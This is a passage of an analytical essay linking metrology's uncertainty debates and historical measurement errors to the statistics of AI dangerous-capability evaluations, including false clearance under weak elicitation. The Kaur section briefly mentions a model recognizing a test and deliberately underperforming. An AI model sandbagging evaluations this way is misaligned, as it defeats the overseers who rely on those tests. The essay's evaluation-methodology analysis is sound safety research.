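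Their most extreme example is a distribution they name after Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punishes arrogance. For 75% intervals, the quantity is 1/9 with probability 1/3, 1/3 with probability 17/27, and 27 with probability 1/27. The interval from the 12.5th to the 87.5th percentile runs from 1/9 to 1/3 and contains about 96% of all draws. But the rare large value raises the mean to about 1.25, so the interval never contains the mean.

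This interpretation explains why the intervals can miss a mean, but it gives the owner of the balance little help. The steel object has one mass, and only the computer draws new values for it. The computer's next draw will fall in the interval 95% of the time even if the laboratory assumes a τ ten times too small, because the same τ determines both the interval and the draw. To learn whether the interval is reliable, the laboratory must still compare it with the object's real mass.

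### Willink's proof and Huang's reply

In 2022 Willink moved from success rates to logic and published what he considers a proof that information about a constant cannot determine a probability distribution for it. *Paradox?* (Willink, 2024) restates the argument, which starts from a premise he finds in the supplement, that each set of information about a quantity corresponds to one probability density. Suppose that two separate sets of information about X correspond to the densities f₁ and f₂. Willink argues that the density for both sets together must be proportional to f₁f₂. If the measurand is a function of X, such as Y = log X, the metrologist can combine the densities and then convert the result to Y, or convert each density to Y and then combine them. Converting a density multiplies it by |dx/dy|. The first route applies this factor once and the second applies it twice, so they give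 different answers unless the factor is constant.

For example, suppose that according to each of two sources, the side of a square plate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 cm. The product of the two densities is also uniform, so the probability that the side is less than 2 cm is 50%. If the metrologist converts to area before multiplying, each density is proportional to 1/√A for an area A between 1 and 9 cm², and their product is proportional to 1/A. The probability that the area is less than 4 cm², which is the same as the side being less than 2 cm, is then ln 4/ln 9, or 63%.

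Hening Huang replied in the journal *Accreditation and Quality Assurance*. According to Willink, Huang accepted the mathematics but called the result a paradox, and used entropy, a measure from information theory, to choose between the two densities. Huang (2022) had already claimed that frequentist and Bayesian inference are virtually equivalent in the analysis of measurement uncertainty, and that unifying them may lead to an indisputable revision of the GUM. Willink answered that choosing between the densities does not address the problem, because both rest on a false premise. In his view, information about a constant consists of facts such as "X is between 0 and 4", and saying that X is more likely to be in one part of this range than another reveals only what the speaker believes.

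The proof works against the premise, but a Bayesian can avoid it by stating a prior. Each source's density already includes a prior, so multiplying the two densities counts the prior twice. If the metrologist starts with a uniform prior for the side and divides by it once, both routes give 50%. As with the tilted scale, someone else could apply the uniform prior to the area instead and get a different figure. Willink accepts that a probability can represent a relative frequency or a subjective degree of belief, and rejects only the claim that it can represent information itself.

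### An interval already computed

Scott Lee (2026), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argues within frequentist theory against the rule that a finished interval's probability of containing the true value can only be 0 or 1. In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee compares the interval to a positive flu test. If 10% of patients have flu, and the test is positive for 75% of patients with flu and negative for 98% of patients without it, then a patient who tests positive has an 81% probability of having flu. Doctors use the 81% even though the patient already either has flu or doesn't.

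Lee separates three kinds of probability. The first belongs to the procedure and is 95% for every interval it produces. The second takes as given whether the interval contains the true value, so it is 0 or 1. The third depends on what the observer knows about the interval and can be anything from 0 to 1. The third matters for a procedure that returns the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. This procedure has 95% coverage, but nobody who has seen the result would be 95% confident in it. Lee proposes using information from after the measurement only when it reduces uncertainty about whether the interval contains the true value, so the probability can stay at 95% if the end points don't help to settle that.

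This weakens the objection that a finished measurement has no probabilities left. It does not justify the 95% when the bias is constant, because Lee assumes a procedure that has 95% coverage for every true value of the unknown. To get 95%, the laboratory must add a distribution of biases to the model, which plays the same role as the 10% of patients with flu. If only 1% of patients have flu, the 81% falls to 27%, and changing τ changes the laboratory's figure in the same way.

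### Where the revision of the GUM stands

The dispute affects the text that laboratories follow. White's *In pursuit of a fit-for-purpose uncertainty guide* describes a proposed revision of the GUM that used objective Bayesian statistics, as the supplements do. By 2017, JCGM had received a recommendation to delay any decision on a "new perspective" for the GUM documents until it had consulted their users more widely.

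The committee has since kept the old text and added new ones. ISO/IEC's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2024), an introduction, uses "GUM" to refer to a suite of documents. According to JCGM, this suite includes the 2008 text, which is still in use worldwide, and the documents that complement it. A laboratory can therefore follow the GUM with either the mainly frequentist calculation of the 2008 text or the Bayesian one of the supplements. ISO/IEC has also drafted a part with worked examples, which compares the traditional calculation with Monte Carlo and Bayesian methods.

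JCGM is correcting the 2008 text too. In 2025, its working group on the GUM reported an inconsistency in how the text treats nonlinear models, such as those with squared terms. According to JCGM, the higher-order terms in such a model affect both the estimate and its uncertainty, and ignoring them can bias the estimate significantly. One of the text's examples handles this correctly, but the main text does not. The working group has circulated a proposed amendment for comment.

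A more basic disagreement is about what uncertainty is. The 1993 GUM defined it as a parameter that describes the dispersion of the values someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand. The introduction that JCGM published in 2023 calls it the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object to the change in *What is measurement uncertainty?* They belong to the working group that maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology, but do not write on its behalf. They argue that the new wording makes uncertainty psychological, ties it to a true value that metrologists usually can't know, and presupposes that the measurand has a single true value, though many everyday measurands don't. They would rather broaden the 1993 definition, but the next edition of the vocabulary may adopt the 2023 wording.

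## How often past measurements fell within their stated uncertainty

A laboratory that promises 95% average coverage has to know how widely biases vary in measurements like its own, whichever definition of uncertainty metrologists adopt. Scientists have often measured the same quantity many times over the decades and stated an uncertainty each time, so later researchers can count how often those uncertainties were large enough.

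### Successive measurements of the same quantity

Laboratories often estimate their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions, according to Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961). Such an estimate measures the random error but misses most of the bias.

In a 1968 address, Youden presented 15 values of the astronomical unit, the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, reprints them with the range that each experimenter gave. No value fell within the range given for the one before it. In 1928, for example, the astronomer Spencer Jones put the distance at between 92.82 and 92.91 million miles, and three years later he put it at between 92.99 and 93.01 million. In 1961, a Caltech team and a Soviet team reported values that differed by about 45 times their combined uncertainty.

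This comparison is a little unfair to the older experimenters, because the newer value has an error too. If two results are equally precise and unbiased, the second falls within one standard deviation of the first only 52% of the time, and within the first's 95% range 83% of the time. But in all 14 of Youden's comparisons, the newer value fell outside the earlier range.

A more direct check is to compare each range with today's value of the astronomical unit, which astronomers defined in 2012 as 149,597,870.7 km (92.9558 million miles). Only two of the 15 ranges contain it.

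Youden's other main example was the speed of light. *Measurement Error*, Cherry's university handout on Youden's address, describes 24 results from about 30 years that spanned 3.5 km/s, although half of the claimed errors were well under 0.5 km/s. Fifteen came from the same type of instrument, the geodimeter, and covered almost the whole range. The laboratories' biases therefore differed even when they used the same method.

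Youden blamed the practice of changing almost nothing within a laboratory but everything when another laboratory repeats the measurement, so that nobody can tell which component caused the difference. An experiment in Ottawa was a partial exception. It measured the acceleration due to gravity by dropping two equally carefully calibrated rules in an evacuated tube, 32 times each. The averages differed by 0.0015 cm/s², about eight times the standard error calculated from the scatter. If the experimenters had used only one rule, they could not have detected its bias.

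Cherry shows how to get more information from the same 64 drops. The experimenters could use two rules, two clocks and two air pressures, and make 16 drops with each of four combinations:

| Run | Rule | Clock | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | low |
| 2 | first | B | high |
| 3 | second | B | low |
| 4 | second | A | high |

To compare the rules, they would set runs 1 and 2 against runs 3 and 4. Each clock and each pressure appears once on each side, so their effects cancel. To compare the clocks, they would set runs 1 and 4 against runs 2 and 3. Each comparison uses all 64 drops. The method estimates how much the results depend on each component, but it cannot detect an error that both rules share. Looking for such errors can be worthwhile even when it doesn't produce a number. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, defend this kind of inquiry with cases from the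 history of measuring the speed of light.

### Recommended values

An individual experimenter might leave some sources of error out of the stated uncertainty. Committees that recommend values for physical constants have less excuse, because they try to include every source. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values with the best modern ones. They found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the real errors.

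*Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports Henrion and Fischhoff's finding that for about 25 years in the early 20th century, the recommended value for the speed of light was more than one standard deviation from the modern value. They obtained similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron.

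The 25 years of misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. A correct one-standard-deviation interval misses the true value 32% of the time, and successive recommendations reuse many of the same measurements, so one bias can cause all the misses. The similar results for other constants are stronger evidence that the committees were overconfident.

Henrion and Fischhoff compared their findings with psychologists' research on calibration. People are well calibrated if the things they consider 95% probable turn out to be true 95% of the time. In laboratory studies, psychologists asked people for probability distributions for quantities the researchers could look up, such as the distance between two places. If people were well calibrated, the true value would fall outside the central 98% of their distributions 2% of the time. According to CCSP, it did so 5% to 50% of the time,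 depending on the study. The central half typically contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time.

In *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, Taylor and Cohen (1990) compared the values that the international committee CODATA had recommended in 1986 with newer results whose uncertainties were 5 to 7 times smaller. The values differed by less than twice the 1986 standard uncertainties, which is roughly the half-width of a 95% interval. Between 2006 and 2010, however, the recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changed by 6.5 standard uncertainties because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation.

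### Forty-one thousand measurements

Comparing old results with modern values works only for quantities that have since been measured much better. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) instead compares measurements of the same quantity with one another. It uses 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity has at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties.

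For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂|/√(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals (β₁ − β₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂), because the true value θ is the same in both results and cancels. If the uncertainties allow correctly for both the biases and the random errors, and everything is normally distributed, z should be below 1.96 for 95% of pairs. The table gives some of Bailey's results, and the last column shows the value of z that 95% of the pairs actually stayed below.

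| Data | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if normal | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Stable particles | 9.1% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| All particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

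Bailey also estimated how single measurements, rather than pairs, are distributed around their centre. These estimates imply that an interval of ±1.96 standard uncertainties contains the centre about 85 to 88% of the time in medicine, particle physics and nuclear physics, and about 70% of the time in comparisons between laboratories. The centre equals the true value only if the biases average to zero.

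Some of the disagreements are not errors of measurement. The most inconsistent medical results concerned how often children had a fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine. The trials probably studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently, so they may not have been measuring the same thing. By contrast, one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 units for water whose true value was about 31, which Bailey considers an obvious mistake.

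Underestimating every uncertainty by the same factor would not explain the table. If all the uncertainties were half as large as they should be, 95% of pairs would have z below 3.9, and only about 1.2% would be above 5. In nuclear physics, the value of z that 95% of pairs fall below is almost the same, but nearly three times as many pairs are above 5. Bailey found that the values of z follow a Student distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has more extreme values. The smaller its parameter ν, the more extreme values it has, and a very large ν gives the normal distribution. The data gave ν between about 1.6 and 3.5. Hanson's *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) had earlier reported ν = 2.6 ± 0.9 from 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles, which agrees with Bailey's 2.75 for particle physics.

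A Student distribution with ν of 2 or less has no finite standard deviation, and ν is 1.64 for the comparisons between laboratories. If the biases follow such a distribution, they have no finite standard deviation τ, and an estimate of τ from past data will jump whenever another extreme result appears. A laboratory could still find a range that covers 95% of cases, but not by adding variances, taking the square root and doubling it.

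Bailey attributes the extreme values to how researchers look for mistakes. They change the conditions, compare the results and investigate any disagreement. These checks are more likely to reveal large biases, so the biases that remain tend to be small, but a few large ones go undetected if the checks are few or have something in common. If biases are initially spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, ν in Bailey's model is roughly the number of independent checks, so a ν of 2 or 3 corresponds to only two or three.

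Some biases take years to identify. At NIST, a ring that positioned radioactive samples slipped slowly for 35 years, which affected several published half-lives. The German national laboratory took eight years to find out why its 1996 value for Newton's gravitational constant was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one.

### Comparisons between laboratories

Most published measurements come from researchers who know roughly what result to expect. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same object or parts of the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results, so these comparisons are the best source of evidence about τ.

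Suppose that five laboratories weigh a steel object with a nominal mass of 1 kg. Their results differ from the nominal mass by −140, −60, 20, 80 and 200 µg, and each laboratory states a standard uncertainty of 50 µg. The average is 20 µg and the standard deviation of the results is 130 µg. If the stated uncertainties were complete, the standard deviation should be about 50 µg. The rest must come from biases that the laboratories have not allowed for. Variances add, so

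τ² = 130² − 50²

which gives τ = 120 µg. With only five laboratories, this figure is uncertain by more than a third. But it suggests that a single laboratory should state an uncertainty of about 130 µg instead of 50 µg.

Chemists call the missing part, τ, "dark uncertainty" because it doesn't appear in any laboratory's list of known errors. Bailey cites a study by Thompson and Ellison of 28 key comparisons, in which national laboratories compare their measurements of important standards. In six of them, the observed spread was more than five times the spread expected from the stated uncertainties. When it is exactly five times, τ is 4.9 times the stated uncertainty.

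The results also depend on what the laboratories measure. Bailey selected the six national laboratories that had reported the most key comparison results for physical standards, such as mass and length. Their disagreements followed a distribution with ν of about 10, so 95% of them should be within about 2 combined uncertainties, almost the same as for a normal distribution. For chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, the same laboratories had a ν of about 2, and the 95% limit is nearly 6 combined uncertainties. A τ from one kind of measurement can therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same laboratory, which makes it harder to choose a population.

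### Biases that everyone shares

Comparing the five laboratories' results cannot reveal a bias common to all of them. If a faulty standard had made every result 100 µg too high, the spread would still be 130 µg and the estimate of τ would still be 120 µg.

When laboratories share a bias, averaging their results makes the 95% interval less likely to contain the true value. The average of five laboratories has a standard error of 58 µg, and its 95% interval would contain the true value only about 60% of the time. With 50 laboratories, the interval would be ±36 µg and would almost never contain it. Adding laboratories narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shared bias, just as taking more readings on a single balance doesn't reduce that balance's bias. The same would happen with several AI evaluators who all used the same inadequate prompts.

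Shared biases also arise without a common standard. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the modern one. *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how experiments of the same period tend to agree, which historians call the bandwagon effect. A physicist whose result is far from the accepted value looks for mistakes, but may stop looking once the result is close to it. Bailey found signs of this effect in physics, where measurements published close together in time are more likely to agree, but not in medicine.

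Comparisons between laboratories remove the effect of expectations, but the laboratories may still use the same models, procedures and types of instrument. Bailey warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. For instance, a new method of counting atoms in silicon gave results inconsistent with earlier ones from watt balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force. More measurements with watt balances alone might not have exposed the inconsistencies. The organizers of one key comparison did not publish the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results".

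Checking old measurements against modern values can miss a bias that both share. This hardly matters for the old speed-of-light measurements, because physicists knew the speed to within about a metre per second by the 1970s, and the old errors were thousands of times larger. It matters more when the modern value depends on the same assumptions as the old one. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) starts from the problem that nobody can know the true value directly, so scientists can judge accuracy only by the errors they later correct. A measurement whose bias nobody has found yet counts as a success in the record, so Bailey treats his rates of disagreement as lower bounds on how often measurements go wrong.

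### What the record is worth to a laboratory

A laboratory that promises 95% average coverage can use past results in its field to correct its intervals. If those results needed 3.5 standard uncertainties for 95% agreement, the laboratory can multiply its standard uncertainty by 3.5 instead of 2. This has an advantage over assuming a value for τ, because the multiplier comes from observed results. But the corrected intervals will have the promised coverage in future work only if future biases follow the same distribution as past ones. Bailey expects measurements at the frontier of a field to keep producing large errors, because every improvement in sensitivity makes smaller systematic effects important.

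A Bayesian can also use this record to correct a prior. If experts who claimed 95% were right about 85% of the time, a metrologist needs a reason to think their own 95% claim is more reliable. Bailey recommends priors that allow for extreme values. Suppose the owner of the balance replaces the normal prior for β, which has τ = 80 µg, with a Student distribution of the same scale and ν = 3. After thousands of weighings, the 95% interval is then ±255 µg instead of ±157 µg. A metrologist with a long record of successful predictions could reasonably keep the narrower interval.

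The record is much less useful for fixed-bias coverage, because other laboratories' errors do not limit the error in a particular reference weight. It can show that a bound is unrealistic. For example, 8% of the pairs in nuclear physics disagree by more than 3 combined uncertainties, so a physicist who assumes that no bias exceeds that amount will sometimes be wrong. A larger bound would fail less often, but Bailey's distributions have no maximum error, so the record cannot supply a bound that always holds.

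## What the statistics of an AI capability test cover

An AI developer who declares a model below a capability threshold is much like a laboratory that certifies an object as lighter than a legal limit. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. The developer counts how often the model succeeds at dangerous tasks and calculates an upper limit for its success rate. That limit can be correct for the test the developer ran but far below what the model can do.

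### From test runs to an upper limit

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a 10% success rate on a class of tasks. The model attempts these tasks n times and succeeds k times. If each attempt, or run, succeeds independently with the same probability p, a low k is unlikely when p is high. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer successes is exactly 5%. The developer needs only an upper limit, because the question is whether the rate could be 10% or more.

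If every run fails, the calculation is short. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is 26% after 10 straight failures, 10.1% after 28 and 9.8% after 29, so it takes 29 straight failures to bring the limit below the 10% threshold and clear the model. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a more capable model would pass less often. The rule therefore keeps the rate of false clearance (declaring a model below the threshold when it is at or above it) under 5%.

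Lower thresholds require more runs. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the required number of consecutive failures for a threshold ε as log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up. This is 299 for a threshold of 1% and 598 for 0.5%. No number of failures proves that the success rate is zero. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average still has a 0.7% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

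A short test also holds back many models that are below the threshold. A model with a 5% success rate has only a 23% chance of failing all 29 runs. A developer who expects a few successes can plan a longer test, since one success in 46 runs or four in 100 also gives a limit below 10%. But the developer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If the developer stops after 29 runs when all of them fail, and otherwise continues to 46 and accepts one success, a model with a success rate of exactly 10% passes 7.2% of the time.

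Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats the claim that a model lacks an ability as a statistical test of this kind. They derive a version that lets the developer check the results after every run. This version compares how well the results so far fit the threshold rate and a lower rate, and stops when the evidence for one is strong enough. When the model really lacks the ability, this takes up to 40% fewer runs on average.

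The statistics also correct for testing several abilities at once. If a developer tests ten independent abilities, each with a 5% risk of false clearance, the chance of at least one false clearance can reach 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean runs needed for each ability from 29 to 51. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

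### When the test draws out too little

These calculations all concern the model's success rate in the test, which depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort the developer uses to draw out what the model can do. Suppose a model would succeed 15% of the time under full elicitation, which puts it above the threshold. With full elicitation, the chance that it fails all 29 runs and the developer falsely clears it is 0.85²⁹, or about 0.9%. If weaker elicitation cuts the success rate from 15% to 3%, that chance rises to 0.97²⁹, or about 41%.

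The elicitation shortfall, here 12 percentage points, acts as the bias β. The upper limit of 9.8% is correct for the visible rate of 3%, but the model's full rate of 15% is above it.

More runs make this worse. The table keeps the rule that the 95% upper limit must be below 10%, and gives the largest number of successes that the rule allows:

| Runs | Successes allowed | False clearance, full elicitation (15% visible) | False clearance, one fifth drawn out (3% visible) |
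|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 46 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04% | 82% |
| 300 | 21 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

A longer test is better at telling a 3% rate from a 10% rate, which helps if the model's real rate is 3%. But this model's real rate is 15% and the test shows only 3%, so a longer test makes false clearance almost certain. Enough runs will reveal the problem if the test draws out more than two thirds of the 15%, because the visible rate is then above the 10% threshold. Below two thirds, enough runs will always clear the model.

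The balance could read high or low, but weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is normally only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the fundamental limits of evaluations.

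Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, builds a similar task to test on, elicits the model's best performance on that task and extrapolates to the real setting. The 95% limit accounts for chance in the test runs. Its formula doesn't account for errors in elicitation or extrapolation, so the limit is an upper bound on the risk only if both are sound.

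### What a clean result is evidence for

A developer can include elicitation in the calculation by asking how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Let q₁ be the probability that a test succeeds in one trial against an unacceptably dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n failures, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

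((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose a dangerous model has a 15% success rate under full elicitation and an acceptable one has 5%. With full elicitation, 29 failures in 29 attempts divide the odds that the model is dangerous by (0.95/0.85)²⁹, or about 25. Someone who started at even odds should then be 96% sure that the model is acceptable. If weaker elicitation cuts both success rates to a fifth, to 3% and 1%, the same 29 failures divide the odds by only 1.8. The same person should then be 64% sure.

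Kaur uses the formula to criticize the common practice of reporting only how often an attack succeeds. If testers succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by 9. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. These rates are illustrative. The success rate against acceptable models is hard to measure because the tester needs a model that is definitely acceptable.

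To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If the test finds the ability in the control only 3% of the time, not finding it in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls, but almost none report how often their tests find the ability in them. The estimate also assumes that the tested model responds to elicitation as the control does. If the tested model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms, the estimate from the control will be too high for that model.

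The formula can also favour the developer, because a benchmark run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence that such outputs are not fairly common. A model that produces harmful output 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing none in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. For a model that does so 0.1% of the time, the chance is 59%, and a developer would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce it to 5%. Kaur therefore recommends that a developer whose 520 prompts produced nothing harmful report a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output, not just the absence of harmful outputs.

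But that limit applies only to the rate under one procedure. However many times a model fails with one set of prompts, it might still succeed with another. A single success that testers can reproduce shows that the model can do the task.

### Reruns, new tasks and new wordings

What the 95% means also depends on what would change if the developer ran the test again. *REIN* (2026), which trains language models to abstain from questions they cannot answer, applies the zero-success formula to repeated answers to one question. If 16 answers are all wrong, the upper limit at 90% confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/16), or 13.4%. This limits the probability that the model in its current state answers that question correctly, and the imagined repetitions are further answers to the same question.

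A regulator usually cares about a whole class of tasks. Suppose a model always solves 15% of the tasks in the class and always fails the rest. A developer who picks one task at random and runs it 29 times has an 85% chance of seeing no successes. That chance falls to 44% with five random tasks run six times each, and to 0.9% with 29 random tasks run once each. The three tests use about the same number of runs, but the 29 runs in the first test amount to a single observation of the class because they all give the same result.

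Real tests are less extreme, because a model may solve a task on some runs and fail on others. Statisticians adjust for this correlation by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would give as much information as about 274 independent prompts. For human red-teaming, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous ones. After an expert's 100 prompts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3% if each prompt counts as a trial, and 95% if the whole campaign counts as one.

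Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's published results for Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Users' risk depends on the share of responses that are harmful, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

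*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards institute NIST published to introduce a February 2026 report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (its performance on the wider population of similar questions). Confidence intervals have to be wider for generalized accuracy because they treat the questions as a random sample, whereas intervals for benchmark accuracy cover only the variation between reruns of the same questions.

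If a model always solves three of a benchmark's 50 tasks and always fails the other 47, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 6%, and further runs would not change that. Its accuracy on the wider class of tasks (generalized accuracy) has a 95% upper limit of 14.8%, so a developer can't conclude that it is below a 10% threshold.

NIST tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to measure but asks them to state their choice.

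Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, put to the model in a similar way. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference from a theory of what ability is. Their formula for the score on one question is

score = θ + s + r + g + ε

where s depends on how the question is worded, r on settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words, and g on context such as the instructions it receives beforehand. They prove that with dependently chosen wordings the data cannot separate s from θ, just as repeated weighings cannot separate the bias of the balance from the mass.

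To estimate s, Jo and Wilson compared the original wording of two benchmarks with many rewordings. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks and found a systematic bias in 38 of the 56 combinations, in some cases as large as 15 percentage points. The bias raised some scores and lowered others, sometimes for different models on the same task.

Testing a model with several wordings of each question turns part of a fixed bias into an error that varies, as using several reference weights would for the balance. However, Jo and Wilson define a model's true accuracy as its average over natural wordings, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the wording that works best. If a model succeeds 3% of the time on average and 15% with the best prompt, a test that averages over prompts estimates the 3% very well but does not estimate the 15%. Rewording also cannot remove a shortfall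 that all the versions share, such as the lack of a tool.

### How developers word their decisions

Developers rarely report threshold decisions in these terms. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On 3 September, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

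A developer would write "cannot rule out" if the upper limit were above the threshold. This wording leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to call the model safe, so they can't clear it with a poor test. OpenAI responded by tightening security and pausing the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses cautious wording for one chemical and biological weapons threshold and definite wording for another. The first, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and treats Opus 5 as though it does. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons and applies if the model can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team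 would otherwise need. Anthropic has "determined" that Opus 5 "does not cross" this threshold.

Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below CB-2 from several kinds of evidence, not from an upper limit on a success rate. On most of the automated tests, Opus 5 did as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model that Anthropic also considered below CB-2. On an automated test of RNA sequence design, Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic treats success on this test as an early sign, but not sufficient evidence, that a model can design new biological sequences. It also considered the results of a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one attempt, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another.

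Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence about a success rate, since the 95% upper limit is still 78%. They are better evidence of how Opus 5 fails, because both times it got stuck checking its own work. But better prompts or tools might prevent that, in which case the failures would reflect the elicitation shortfall. To reduce this shortfall, Anthropic included a version without safeguards and reported the best score of several versions, but it acknowledges that drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness remains "challenging and error-prone" even for experts.

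The wording for later models is similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and describes it as "far from substituting" for the company's own researchers. The blogger thezvi commented on the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but asked what higher number would have made Anthropic decide otherwise.

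Some decisions rest on people's opinions instead of test runs. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

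Neither company attaches a percentage to any of these decisions. Neither defines its threshold as a success rate, so there is no equivalent of the 10% to compare an upper limit with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words instead, such as that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one test result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, which are needed to calculate a limit.

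## Which reading can support a 95% claim about a capability threshold

A developer who did put a percentage on a threshold decision might claim "95% confidence that this model is below the threshold". Suppose again that the threshold is a 10% success rate under full elicitation and that the model failed all 29 test runs. The runs give a 95% upper limit just under 10%, but only for the success rate under the developer's own elicitation. To make that claim about the model's full ability, the developer also has to know something about the elicitation shortfall, and what they have to know depends on how they read the 95%.

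### An upper bound on the shortfall

Under the fixed-bias reading, the 95% coverage has to hold for every shortfall the developer can't exclude. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on the shortfall, which is easiest to state as the smallest share f of the model's full success rate that the test could draw out. If u is the 95% upper limit on the visible rate, then u/f is a 95% upper limit on the full rate, and the developer can clear the model if u/f is below 10%. The table gives the number of runs this takes if the model fails all of them.

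| Smallest share the test might draw out | Visible limit must be below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 29 |
| Two thirds | 6.7% | 44 |
| Half | 5% | 59 |
| One fifth | 2% | 149 |
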